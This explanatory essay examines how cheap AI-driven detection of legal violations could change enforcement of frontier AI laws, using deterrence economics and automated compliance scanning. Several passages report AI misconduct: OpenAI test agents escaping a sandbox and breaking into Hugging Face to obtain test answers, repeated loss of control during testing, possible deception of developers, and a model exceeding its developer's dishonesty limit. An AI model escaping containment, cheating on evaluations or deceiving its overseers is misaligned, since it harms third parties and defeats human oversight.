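# How Cheap Automated Detection of Violations Could Reshape Enforcement of AI Regulation

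## What AI developers must do, and how a violation comes to cost them

Automated detection of legal violations means using software to search a company's documents, products and data for signs that it has broken the law. Regulators, plaintiffs' lawyers and outside analysts have used it for years in securities, privacy and website accessibility. Language models have made the search much cheaper, since a model can check a long safety report against a statute in minutes. The companies that build these models now have to obey laws written specifically for them, and anyone can use the same tools to look for violations. Will AI developers comply more if finding violations becomes nearly free?

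A company that breaks a rule is penalized only if several things happen in turn. Someone must notice the violation and be able to prove it to the standard that a court or agency will accept. A person or body with the legal right to act must then decide to do so. Finally, the court or agency must rule against the company and impose a sanction, which may be a fine, damages, or an order to change its conduct. If any of these steps fails, the company suffers nothing beyond embarrassment.

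AI lowers the cost of detecting violations more than the cost of the later steps in enforcement, where its effect is uneven. A dated copy of a web page may prove what a company published, but outsiders can't learn from public documents what its engineers did in a test they never wrote up. A model can draft a legal complaint, but its user still needs the legal right to file it. Rulings still take as long as judges and officials need to make them, and legislatures set the sanctions.

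Suppose, for illustration, that a given breach has a 10% chance of being noticed. If it is noticed, there is a 50% chance of proving it, then a 20% chance that someone with the right to act does so, and then a 50% chance of a ruling against the company. The overall chance of a sanction is 0.5%. If the breach were certain to be noticed and nothing else changed, that chance would rise to only 5%. For a breach that no outsider can see, it would stay at 0.5%.

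Whether anyone acts on a violation depends heavily on who may sue. A statute contains a private right of action if it lets private parties sue over a violation, not just the government. In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Statutory damages are a sum the law sets for each violation or victim, which the company owes even if no one proves the amount of the loss. Together, these can turn a small defect into a very large claim. At a hypothetical $1,000 per person, a faulty notice that 50,000 people saw could in theory lead to a $50 million claim. The state laws written for the most capable AI models do not provide for such claims. In California and Illinois, for instance, only the attorney general may sue.

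### The laws and the duties

Three American states have passed such laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) begins to apply on the same day, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the act's framework and audit duties start later, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the audits to January 1, 2028. So in December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three that developers can violate.

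The three laws are similar. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York adopted the same revenue test by amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois "closely tracks" the definitions of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

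The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which applies in stages, covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules. A Code of Practice details what makers of general-purpose models should do under the Act.

The central duty in all of them is to have and follow a frontier framework, a document in which a developer of the most capable models states how it assesses and limits severe risks. California's version must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly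 and conspicuously publish" the framework. The developer must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 relies on transparency and sets no required level of safety for models, which a California Assembly analysis described as a "very light-touch approach." The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Developers therefore write many of their own rules, and a developer that breaks them can be penalized up to $1 million under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design and disclose their practices and government bodies check the claims.

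People outside government can do some of that checking. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. SB 53 lets it do so in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. An outsider can compare the system card with the developer's framework. If the framework requires a safeguard for any model above a certain threshold, and the system card shows that the model is above it but doesn't mention the safeguard, the developer may not have followed its framework.

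The second duty is to report serious incidents, and outsiders have far less information for checking whether developers comply with it. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, and the duty there arises as soon as a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The bill that Illinois legislators passed in May 2026 also had a 72-hour limit, as *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* reported. The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident.

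*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three state laws define an incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

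Other duties reach well beyond the frontier companies:

- **Publishing documentation.** The legislative digest of SB 53 that CalMatters hosts describes an older California duty on developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used for training.
- **Disclosing facts to users.** Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.
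- **Protecting personal data.** The same Act bans AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. General privacy law applies on top of it.
- **Avoiding discrimination.** Here the duty often comes from laws that predate the technology. In January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, warned businesses that existing state laws already forbid using AI to discriminate, as Clough (2025), in *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'*, reported.

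### What an outsider can see

A violation is externally visible if an outsider can find it in published documents or by using the product. It is internal if it can be found only through the company's records, systems or staff. Most of the duties can be broken in either way.

| Duty | Externally visible breach | Internal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier framework and follow it | No framework online, or a system card that contradicts it | Skipping a review that the framework promises |
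| Report serious incidents | Hardly any | Keeping quiet about an incident |
| Publish documentation | A missing or empty page | Leaving a dataset out of the description |
| Disclose facts to users | A chatbot without the required notice | Hardly any |
| Protect personal data | A website that sends visitors' data to advertisers without consent | Training on records that the company had no right to use |
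| Avoid discrimination | Different answers to test inputs that differ only in sex or race | Skewed outcomes in a client's hiring files |

Outsiders can generally see whether a company has published something, but not whether what it published is true. The duty to inform users comes closest to being fully checkable from outside, because the breach happens on the user's own screen. Incident reporting is much harder to check, partly because incidents happen out of public view. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the full act, shows that the reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, but an outsider who learns of an incident still cannot look up whether the developer reported it.

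Published documents can also be incomplete, because SB 53 lets developers redact a framework or system card to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A tool that finds no problems in a redacted framework has checked only the text the developer chose to publish.

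Illinois deals with internal violations differently. It will be the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor with access to company records could find a skipped review that a scan of public documents would miss. CSIS reports that California and New York considered similar requirements and dropped them.

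Even a visible breach can be hard to prove. In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, critics alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, citing a risk rating that the company itself had published. This account comes from a thin source, a post titled *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) on the site Intelligibberish. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, took this as a way to avoid admitting that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The alleged breach was easy to notice, but better automated detection would not settle the dispute over what OpenAI's wording meant.

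### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

The best-documented case to move along this chain so far began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Outsiders could not have read about it when it happened, because one of the models involved was unreleased and SB 53 does not require a transparency report on a model until the developer deploys it.

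Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach and disclosed it on July 16, describing more than 17,000 automated actions, as KQED reported. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

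It was unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A legal commentary by Arnold and Llerena had reached much the same view in July, though more hesitantly. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out the categories that require harm. The agents may have deceived their developer, and the test was arguably not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but it was hard to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A court could still disagree with Snow and the commentary. If they are right, OpenAI could lawfully have filed no report, and even perfect detection would have found no reporting violation.

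Attorney General Bonta took another legal route on November 16, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint also seeks civil penalties.

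The two sides disagree most about proof. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and was facing a problem that every major laboratory has identified. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, an admission that shows what legal powers can add to outside analysis. The complaint came four months after the attack, and there has been no ruling or sanction yet.

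The list of duties is likely to grow. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The amendment would make developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident fits that description. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On November 18, two days after the lawsuit, the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

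## How the chance of being caught changes the incentive to comply

Most economic work on deterrence builds on the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and punishment* (1968), which argues that people break a law if they expect to gain more by doing so than by using their time and money on something else. Becker meant the argument to cover tax evasion and white-collar violations as well as robbery, so it applies fairly easily to companies.

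A company that violates a rule saves or earns an amount G and has a probability p of bearing a sanction F. If it weighs only money, it complies when the expected penalty, p × F, is at least G. If skipping a safety review saves $200,000 and the sanction is $1 million, the company does the review only if it thinks it would have at least a 20% chance of paying the sanction if it didn't.

Becker used p for the overall probability of conviction. To see what automated detection changes, it helps to split p into three factors, so that p = d × a × w:

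- d is the detection probability, the chance that someone outside the responsible team notices a given violation.
- a is the chance that someone with the right to act does so, once the violation has come to light.
- w is the chance that the action succeeds, which includes proving the case and surviving an appeal.

Software mostly raises the chance that a violation is detected. *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement* (Maxman and St. Julien, 2026) reports, for instance, that American fraud investigations under the False Claims Act increasingly start from anomalies that AI-assisted analysis finds in public data. But even when a regulator detects a violation and imposes a fine, the fine can be overturned. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court overturned the fine on appeal in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on the substance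 (techieray, *Top 10 enforcement patterns*).

The expected penalty depends heavily on the size of the sanction, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that d rises from 0.05 to 0.9 while a stays at 0.2 and w at 0.5. The chance of a sanction rises 18-fold, from 0.005 to 0.09. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the expected penalty rises from at most $5,000 to at most $90,000. If the law instead sets statutory damages of $5,000 for each of 100,000 users, it rises from $2.5 million to $45 million.

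| Sanction | Expected penalty at d = 0.05 | Expected penalty at d = 0.9 | Penalty if a sanction were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at $1 million | $5,000 | $90,000 | $1 million |
| Statutory damages, $500 million in total | $2.5 million | $45 million | $500 million |

The first row resembles California's SB 53. Even the smallest developers that count as large under that law take in about $1.4 million a day. For them, an expected penalty of $90,000 is roughly an hour and a half of revenue, and a $1 million penalty that is certain to be imposed is less than a day's. Revenue isn't profit, but a violation that lets such a company release a model a week early could easily be worth more than the penalty. Better detection barely matters here, because the penalty is too small even when it is certain. European fines are larger. The AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,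 whichever is higher, for a missing chatbot notice, according to PPC Land's *Article 50 fines hit 3% turnover* (2026).

In the second row, the same improvement in detection adds $42.5 million to the expected penalty. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm the violation does.

### The penalty that matches the harm

Consider a factory that can either haul its waste to a disposal site or dump it, an example from Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. Hauling costs G, and dumping causes harm h to other people. Counting everyone's costs, the factory should dump the waste only if G is greater than h. Left to itself, it will dump the waste whenever G is greater than p × F. The two conditions coincide if p × F = h, so the right sanction is

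F = h/p.

A factory that is certain to have to pay for the harm it causes should pay an amount equal to that harm, but if it pays only a tenth of the time, it should pay ten times as much. This rule goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and Becker made it central to the modern theory of enforcement.

Suppose the violation in the second row does $10 million of harm. When p is 0.005, the rule gives a sanction of $2 billion, or $20,000 per user. When p is 0.09, it gives about $111 million, or $1,111 per user. Statutory damages of $5,000 per user were therefore too low before detection improved, because the expected penalty was only $2.5 million. After detection improved, they were more than four times too high. They match the rule only when p is 0.02, which here means outsiders notice one violation in five.

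Sanctions that lawmakers set for rare detection should come down as detection improves. But a sum written into a statute stays the same until the legislature amends it. If the chance of detection rises 18-fold before then, the expected penalty also rises 18-fold without a vote.

Antitrust lawyers made a version of this argument long before AI. American law lets private antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their loss, a multiple that fits violations with a one-in-three chance of detection. *Antitrust Treble Damages and Economic Efficiency* quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's objection that this multiple is too high for mergers and most exclusionary practices, which are much harder to hide. Posner wanted plaintiffs in such cases to recover only their actual loss.

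Becker argued that a state might choose to catch few offenders because police, judges and juries are expensive, while a higher fine costs the state almost nothing. If lawbreakers care only about the average outcome, the state can halve the chance of being caught (p), double the fine (F), deter just as many people and save money. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours enormous fines that almost nobody pays. Becker thought it might help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

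Cheap detection weakens that case for large fines. Polinsky and Shavell show that if people dislike risk and raising the probability of a sanction cost nothing, the best policy would be to sanction every violation and set the fine equal to the harm. AI doesn't make raising that probability free, because a sanction requires proof and judgment as well as detection. But it does favor smaller, more frequent penalties, to the extent that agencies and courts can keep up.

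By this rule, a cap is too low if it is less than h/p, because the company's expected fine is then less than the harm it causes. A $1 million cap is too low for any violation that does more than $1 million of harm, even if a sanction is certain. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, so the cap is the main limit on deterring its most serious violations.

Expected penalties can also be so high that they cause over-deterrence, where firms give up lawful, useful activity or spend more on precautions than the avoided harm would have cost. How much over-deterrence the $45 million in the example would cause depends on whether a company can be sure of complying. Strict liability makes anyone who causes the harm pay, while fault-based liability applies only to those who fell short of a required standard. Polinsky and Shavell show that a fine larger than the harm does not cause over-deterrence under a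 fault standard that courts apply without mistakes, because companies meet the standard and never pay.

High expected penalties are most dangerous when the rules are vague. A developer that can't predict how a court will read a frontier framework with disputed wording, like OpenAI's, may hold back something useful to avoid a penalty. The duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot carries little of this risk, because a developer can comply by displaying the notice. An excessive penalty there mostly guarantees that the notice appears.

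### Enforcers who work for profit

In the simple model, an agency chooses how hard to look for violations. Under many laws, private lawyers make that choice, and they look for profitable cases. In 1974, Becker and the economist George Stigler proposed letting private firms do most enforcement and keep the fines they won. The debate that followed is a good guide to what happens when violations become cheaper to find.

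*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974), a working paper published the next year, argued that private enforcers would pursue too many cases. In its model, many firms compete, and the first to catch and convict a violator keeps the fine. The $2 billion sanction from the earlier example is that large only because the state expected to catch one violator in 200 and wanted to save on enforcement. A public agency can set the fine that high without raising the detection rate, but profit-seeking lawyers will search harder for a $2 billion prize until the cost of finding another case uses up the expected winnings. The detection rate will then rise above the one in 200 used to set the fine.

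Cheaper search makes this worse. In the Landes and Posner model, enforcers cut back when convictions cost more to win, which lowers p, the chance of being caught. Lower costs draw in more lawyers, and p rises until the profits are gone. However, Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and they said that a preference for public enforcement would need a comparison with actual public agencies.

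Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found nearly the opposite for violations that do enough harm. Private enforcers then do too little, even if they work more cheaply than the state, provided that fines are enough to deter most potential violators or that certain other conditions hold. When the harm is very large, society wants to deter almost everyone, which takes a high chance of detection and therefore a lot of spending. But if deterrence works, few violators are left to fine, and a private enforcer, unlike a government, has to cover its costs from fines.

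The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of violations. A missing notice that carries statutory damages is easy to find and does modest harm, but the total award is large, so Landes and Posner's worry applies. A developer that secretly skips its safeguards against catastrophic misuse is hard to catch and could do immense harm. Polinsky's worry applies here, because there may be only a handful of such developers and a law firm could search for years without winning a fine.

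In *The Level of Litigation*, Steven Shavell (1999) explained the mismatch without assuming anything about how enforcers compete. Someone deciding whether to sue ignores the legal costs that the suit imposes on others and its effect on how carefully future defendants behave. Ignoring the costs leads to too many suits, and ignoring the effect on behavior leads to too few. Suppose that a plaintiff can spend $1,000 to win $3,000, while the defendant and the court spend $5,000 on the case. The plaintiff will sue even if the suit changes nobody's conduct and is therefore a pure waste. If the plaintiff would instead spend $1,000 to win $500, nobody would sue, even if the threat of such suits would prevent $1 million of harm. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, described the same gap in decisions about settlement and how much to spend at trial.

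A tool that cuts the plaintiff's cost from $1,000 to $100 makes both suits profitable. That is good in the second case but bad in the first, where it may also encourage nuisance settlements, in which a defendant pays to end a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. Lower search costs therefore increase the number of wasteful suits as well as useful ones.

Cheap automated detection weakens one traditional argument for public enforcement but strengthens another. Polinsky and Shavell point out that private parties may not build expensive information systems, such as fingerprint databases, because they can't capture all the benefits. A lawyer with access to a language model no longer needs to build much. Polinsky and Shavell also object that if anyone may claim the reward, many people search for the same violators and duplicate each other's work. Cheap scanning worsens this problem because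 it costs less to join the search.

### Reporting one's own violation

A company can also report its own violation instead of waiting for someone else to find it. A higher chance of detection makes self-reporting more attractive.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to Becker's model. A violator that reports itself pays a smaller sanction, r, for certain, while one that stays silent pays the full sanction, F, with probability p. A company that weighs only money reports if r is no more than the expected sanction for staying silent, p × F.

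With the $1 million cap and a 0.005 probability of being caught (p), the company will report its own violation only if the reduced sanction is $5,000 or less. If p rises to 0.09, it will accept up to $90,000. Better detection therefore lets a regulator raise the reduced sanction and still get companies to report. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't need to investigate companies that have already reported. Kaplow and Shavell note that self-reporting also benefits those who dislike risk, because it replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one.

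The discount for self-reporting has to be about the right size. If the reduced penalty (r) equals the chance of being caught (p) times the full penalty (F), companies commit just as many violations as before, because the average penalty for violating hasn't changed. A full amnesty would produce plenty of reports, but a company could then violate the rule, confess and keep the gain.

An AI developer that reports its own violation may give evidence to private plaintiffs or to a regulator in another country. The company will add the resulting costs, which the model omits, to r. If follow-on suits would cost more than $90,000, the company wouldn't gain from reporting even if California waived its penalty entirely. Self-reporting would be most valuable for internal violations, but outside scanning doesn't detect those, so p stays at 0.005 and the most the company will pay to confess stays at $5,000.

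OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had gone public. This timing is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence of the company's motives. Regulators can also reward openness less precisely than with a fixed discount. The European Commission has said that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI did, can count on "increased trust", according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

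### When the firm changes the violation

Companies watch what enforcers do and adjust, and enforcers adjust in turn, whereas the company in Becker's model decides only once. Economists call the simplest version of this interaction an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the game has no stable outcome in which each side always does the same thing. The inspector has no reason to inspect a company that always complies, but without inspections the company has no reason to comply. In equilibrium both sides act unpredictably, so some inspection and some violation always remain.

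The violation rate depends on the cost of inspection. Suppose an inspection costs $10,000 and catching a violation is worth $100,000 to the regulator. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 10%, so the violation rate settles at 10%. If the cost of an inspection falls to $1,000, the rate falls to 1%. This is the optimistic case for AI, but it requires AI to make the whole inspection cheaper. If half of the original $10,000 pays for a scan and the other half pays for an official's time, making the scan free lowers the rate only to 5%.

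*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a game between a regulator and a firm that can adapt after being caught. The regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm then decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can either stop or pay to redesign it so that the harm continues in a form the regulator has to detect all over again. For example, a website that illegally sends visitors' data to advertisers could reroute the data through its own server, where a tool that monitors browser traffic won't detect it.

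Because sanctions are capped, the game has three Markov perfect equilibria, in which each side responds in the best way to the current situation and not to the whole history. In full compliance, the firm never commits the violation. In "harm until recognition", it commits the violation until the regulator catches it. In persistent redesign, it keeps producing new versions of the violation.

A simplified example, which is not the paper's own model, shows how all three can arise. In this example, a violation earns a firm $100,000 a month until the regulator recognizes it, the sanction is $300,000 each time, and a redesign costs $100,000. Only the chance that the regulator recognizes the current version in a given month varies.

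| Monthly chance of recognition | Average life of a version | Earnings per version | What pays best for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | $2 million | Redesign every time |
| 20% | 5 months | $500,000 | Redesign every time |
| 30% | 3.3 months | $333,000 | Start, then stop when caught |
| 40% | 2.5 months | $250,000 | Never start |

Redesigning pays if the new version earns more than $400,000, which covers the $100,000 redesign and the $300,000 sanction that will eventually follow. The first version needs no redesign, so it only has to earn more than $300,000. That is why, at 30%, the firm releases the first version but doesn't redesign it.

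From the first row to the second, the regulator makes its monitoring four times as effective and brings four times as many cases against the firm. But the firm still violates the rule every month, so the public suffers as much harm as before. The extra monitoring reduces harm only when the monthly chance of being caught passes 25%.

Jin and colleagues similarly prove that AI monitoring can make the firm stop when caught instead of continuing to redesign, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. The firm can also use AI, which raises the threshold. In the example, if AI cuts the cost of a redesign to $20,000, a version has to earn only $320,000 to be worth making. The firm then goes back to redesigning endlessly, even with a 30% monthly chance of being caught, which was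 enough to stop it before.

The result implies that regulators who buy a modest monitoring system shouldn't count on a modest improvement. The model fits conduct that can take many forms, such as collecting personal data or steering users. It applies less to duties such as publishing a frontier framework, which is either on the company's website or not, so there is little to redesign. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article, develops the same idea for algorithmic pricing and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. It also distinguishes detection from recognition, and argues that successful enforcement depends on how fast agencies learn new patterns of conduct. A tool that finds only known patterns would do poorly against a firm that keeps changing its conduct.

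Human review is the other limit. Jin and colleagues find that when officials must check what the AI flags and have little time to do so, the tool's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it detects. For example, suppose a tool scans 10,000 products, of which 100 break the law. It catches 90 of the violations but also wrongly flags 5% of the lawful products, producing 495 false positives. If officials have time to check only 100 of the flagged products, they will find about 15 real violations. If the tool caught 99 of the violations instead, they would find about 17. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the lawful products, they would find about 48.

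Even an error-free tool runs into the same limit if the agency can bring only a fixed number of cases. Suppose there are 1,000 violations a year, and the agency can pursue ten and wins half of those. With d at 0.05, it learns of 50 violations and acts on a fifth of them, which gives the earlier value of p, 0.005. With d at 0.9, it learns of 900 but can still pursue only ten, so a falls from 20% to about 1% and p is still 0.005. The first worked example assumed that a stayed the same as d rose, which overstates the benefit of better detection for an overstretched regulator.

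Many regulators are overstretched. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) reports that agency heads from both American parties routinely complain to Congress that they lack resources. An agency can still use better detection to choose more serious cases from the 900, which would deter the worst violations even if *p* stayed the same on average. Under laws that let private plaintiffs sue, *a* need not fall in the same way, because plaintiffs have no fixed quota.

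### What the formula leaves out

In all these models, companies weigh the money they could lose to official sanctions. But Becker's equation for the number of offences also has a variable for everything besides p and the punishment that affects the decision, including a person's willingness to break the law. A more law-abiding population commits fewer offences at any given penalty.

Reputation may matter more than the fine for an AI developer. Landes and Posner observed that most contracts are "enforced" simply by the threat of taking future business elsewhere. Customers and investors don't have to wait for a ruling, so the expected reputational loss depends on d but not on a or w. If exposure alone would cost a developer $5 million in lost business, raising d from 0.05 to 0.9 raises the expected loss from $250,000 to $4.5 million. Under a $1 million cap, the expected legal penalty would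 be $90,000, one-fiftieth of that loss. This is the best theoretical reason to think that cheap detection could improve compliance with a law like SB 53, despite its small penalties. The effect depends on people caring about what the tools find, and they may lose interest if every company is accused of something each week.

A developer that follows its safety framework because its staff believe in it will do so whether the chance of detecting a violation is 5% or 90%. For that company, better detection changes only the number of false accusations it has to answer. The gains in compliance come from companies that would otherwise cut corners, and no one knows what share of AI developers that is.

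Sanctions need not be fines. Georgetown Law wants agencies to have the authority to order companies to redesign defective products, and to investigate and name the individuals responsible. A redesign order can cost a company far more than $1 million, and it limits future harm even if it deters nobody. Naming individuals puts pressure on the managers who made the decision, who might not be deterred by a fine that shareholders pay.

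If a company weighs only money, making it give up the profits from a violation deters it only when it is certain to lose them. Otherwise, it must also face a penalty. If a violation earns $10 million and the company has a 9% chance of having to return it, the company still keeps $9.1 million on average. California has asked for both the return of profits and civil penalties in its suit against OpenAI.

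Some evidence suggests that the chance of punishment matters more than its size. Becker cited judges who believed this, and two early statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States. The studies usually found that crime responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In both cases the response was generally less than proportional, so a 10% rise in the probability cut crime by less than 10%. If companies behave the same way, an 18-fold rise in d would deter violations more than an 18-fold rise in F, though less than the formula might suggest. But the studies covered crimes such as burglary and robbery, and a company with lawyers and insurance may treat risk quite differently.

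Deterrence depends on how likely a company thinks it is to be caught. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models people who can't see data on past detections and who offend only if they expect the monitoring rate to be below a certain threshold. A regulator that quietly starts to scan every system card will find more violations, but it won't prevent any until developers learn, or guess, that it is scanning.

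## What automated tools can find, and how often they are right

A regulator, law firm or watchdog that wants to scan every system card needs software that does six jobs. It must collect documents or product outputs, turn a legal duty into questions that this material can answer, retrieve the passages that bear on each question, have one or more models judge those passages, rank the resulting flags, and send the most important ones to a person. Early mistakes carry through to the end, so even a very good model can't judge compliance reliably if it receives the wrong page.

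### From a web page to a flag

Collecting documents is the easiest part of automated detection. Applied Social Media Lab's *Transparency Hub announcement* (2026) describes a Harvard tool that detects when a company changes a policy document, downloads the new version and uses AI to check the quality of the capture. The tool covers more than 300 social media companies and lets users compare versions side by side, according to Applied Social Media Lab's *Transparency Hub is now open source* (2026). A similar archive for AI developers would help outsiders check whether developers publish changes to their frameworks as SB 53 requires. It would also preserve the old wording if a company edited a page after a complaint.

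Many changes are trivial, though. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, reported an update to an OpenAI framework page after comparing captures from September 2 and 4, 2026, but OpenAI had only swapped one related link for another.

The next step is to write the questions, the simplest of which is whether a document exists. After SpaceXAI launched its model Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that the company may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Software can check for a missing report with almost no legal reasoning, although someone should check that the crawler didn't overlook the page.

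Numerical limits are nearly as easy to check. In August 2025 xAI, which then developed Grok, published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The watchdog AI Lab Watch spotted the mismatch in company documents, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI broke a promise but did not violate that law. Still, the case shows that even a numerical limit can leave room for dispute about what it covers.

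Most duties don't specify a number to check against. Before a model can check a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards, someone has to break it into narrower questions, which requires interpreting the law.

Retrieval is hard because developers have no common format for documentation. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards, the descriptions that developers post with models on Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. If a search misses the right passage, the judging model will report an omission, just as it would for a real violation.

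Mamirov and colleagues also built a pipeline that does everything except the final human review. It works through a checklist that draws on the EU AI Act and a Stanford transparency index. For each item, it generates search queries and pulls passages from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models separately label the item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decides. The items carry different weights, so the results come out roughly in order of importance, and a missing test for deception lowers a developer's score more than a missing note on energy use. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, another 20%.

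Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucinations and child safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

Mamirov and colleagues call these scores "compliance", but they measure how complete a developer's disclosures are, not whether they are true. A developer would get full marks for describing in detail a test it never ran, but would lose points for describing a properly run test in one vague sentence. Even xAI scored near the top, only months after releasing a model that far exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty.

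### Whether models can judge compliance

It is harder to decide whether a described practice satisfies the law than whether a document mentions the practice. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on judging compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sets credit scores.

Companies publish almost none of the technical documentation that the Act requires for such systems, so the team had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1, for a very low probability of compliance, to 5, for a very high one. Ten models then rated the same excerpts under very similar instructions.

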